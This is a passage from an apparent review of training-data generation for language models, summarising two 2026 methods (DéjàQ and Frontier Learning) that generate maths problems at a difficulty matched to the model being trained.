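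Difficulty can also guide the generation of problems throughout training, as it did in Deliberate Practice for images. *DéjàQ* (2026) keeps an archive of maths problems, uses a language model to alter them, and retains the versions from which the current model can learn most. The paper reports better in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. It also found that models that had already been through further training struggled to write valid problems at the right level, possibly because the model writing the problems had fallen behind the model being trained.

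*Frontier Learning* (2026) generates problems with a program instead of a language model, and searches for the program settings that produce problems at the edge of what the model being trained can solve. Unlike the Countdown schedules, this method does not require knowing in advance which settings are harder. The search takes little compute, but it can produce only the kinds of problem that someone has already programmed.
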